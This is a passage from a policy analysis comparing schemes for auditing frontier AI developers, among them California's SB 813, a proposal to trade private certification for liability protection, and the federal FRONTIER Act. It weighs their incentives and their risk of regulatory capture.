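BSA, a software industry group, objected that SB 813 sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The law requires the agency to consider technical expertise and independence, and legislators could reasonably leave the details to officials who will revise them. But if those officials set weak requirements, unqualified firms could sell an official-looking approval.

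Companies also have little reason to volunteer for an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have let verifiers give developers some protection from lawsuits, according to Thomas. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A careful developer might still value that evidence, but because audits are voluntary, they won't catch careless developers who don't request one.

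SB 813 does create some formal coordination. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would help identify standards, but the state would decide which to use, so officials could draw on the companies' knowledge without giving them a vote.

### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball's April 2025 paper proposes a much stronger reason for developers to volunteer. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards. A developer that joined one and met its standards couldn't be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, when a customer misused its model. Developers that stayed out would remain fully liable. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would examine a company's practices as a whole instead of each model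 separately.

Ball argues that nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, so different methods should be tried in competition with one another. He also expects a private body to ease antitrust problems, because developers could give it sensitive safety findings and it could pass on what others needed to know without rivals having to talk directly.

Competition among certifiers could also reward the most lenient one. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and cuts the expected damage from misuse from $100 million to $20 million. A developer that has to pay for the damage installs the safeguard, because spending $40 million reduces its expected liability by $80 million. A developer with legal protection installs it only if its certifier requires it, and the developer can choose a certifier that doesn't. Victims of misuse would then lose both the safeguard and the right to sue the developer.

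Supporters of this model reply that the government could withdraw a bad certifier's authority. In the version Thomas describes, all of the certifier's members would then lose their protection, even if only one had been careless, so they would want strict rules and honest inspections. Thomas points out that this works poorly for a small certifier, since a sole member has no other members to put pressure on it. With the five or so largest developers spread across several certifiers, most certifiers would be small. The government would also have to be willing to expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once, and the companies might reasonably doubt that it would.

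The offer is also weakest for the worst harms. Thomas argues that developers already discount liability for a catastrophe, because the damages would exceed everything they own. Protection from a claim they could never pay in full is worth little to them. They may want protection more for ordinary misuse, such as fraud, and the certifier would have to use that interest to get them to take precautions against catastrophes too.

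### How much the firms would still have to agree on

| | Who drafts | Who enforces | Who pays | What happens to a bad checker | Coordination among rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standards organisation** | Committees of company engineers, experts and officials | The organisation, over its members only | Mainly members | Loses recognition | High |
| **Self-regulatory organisation** | The organisation, subject to an agency's approval | The organisation and the agency | Members, through compulsory fees | The agency overrules or sanctions it | Very high, but under statute |
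| **FRONTIER Act** | The Under Secretary sets minimum rules, and each verifier proposes its tests | The US and state governments | Each developer hires its verifier | Loses its licence, with little risk of lawsuits | Low |
| **SB 813** | A state agency, advised by working groups | Nobody makes developers take part | Companies that ask for an assessment | Can lose its designation | Moderate, in meetings the state convenes |
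| **Certification for legal protection** | Competing private bodies | Each body, by withdrawing protection | Probably members | Loses its authority, perhaps along with its members' protection | Low to moderate, through the body |

If capture is the main worry, the federal bill is the best starting point because it requires the least agreement among competitors and still binds the largest of them. It would be much stronger if a public office chose the verifiers and paid them with fees from the developers. Compulsory fees would also help with the shortage of public expertise, because they could pay for government engineers to repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

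A self-regulatory organisation would probably learn more from the companies than a regulator would, and update its tests faster. It would also give the companies a lawful forum for agreeing how long they should all wait before releasing a model. Supporters of a pacing agreement may see that as the main attraction, but the supervisor would have to be able to tell whether a delay was for safety or profit.
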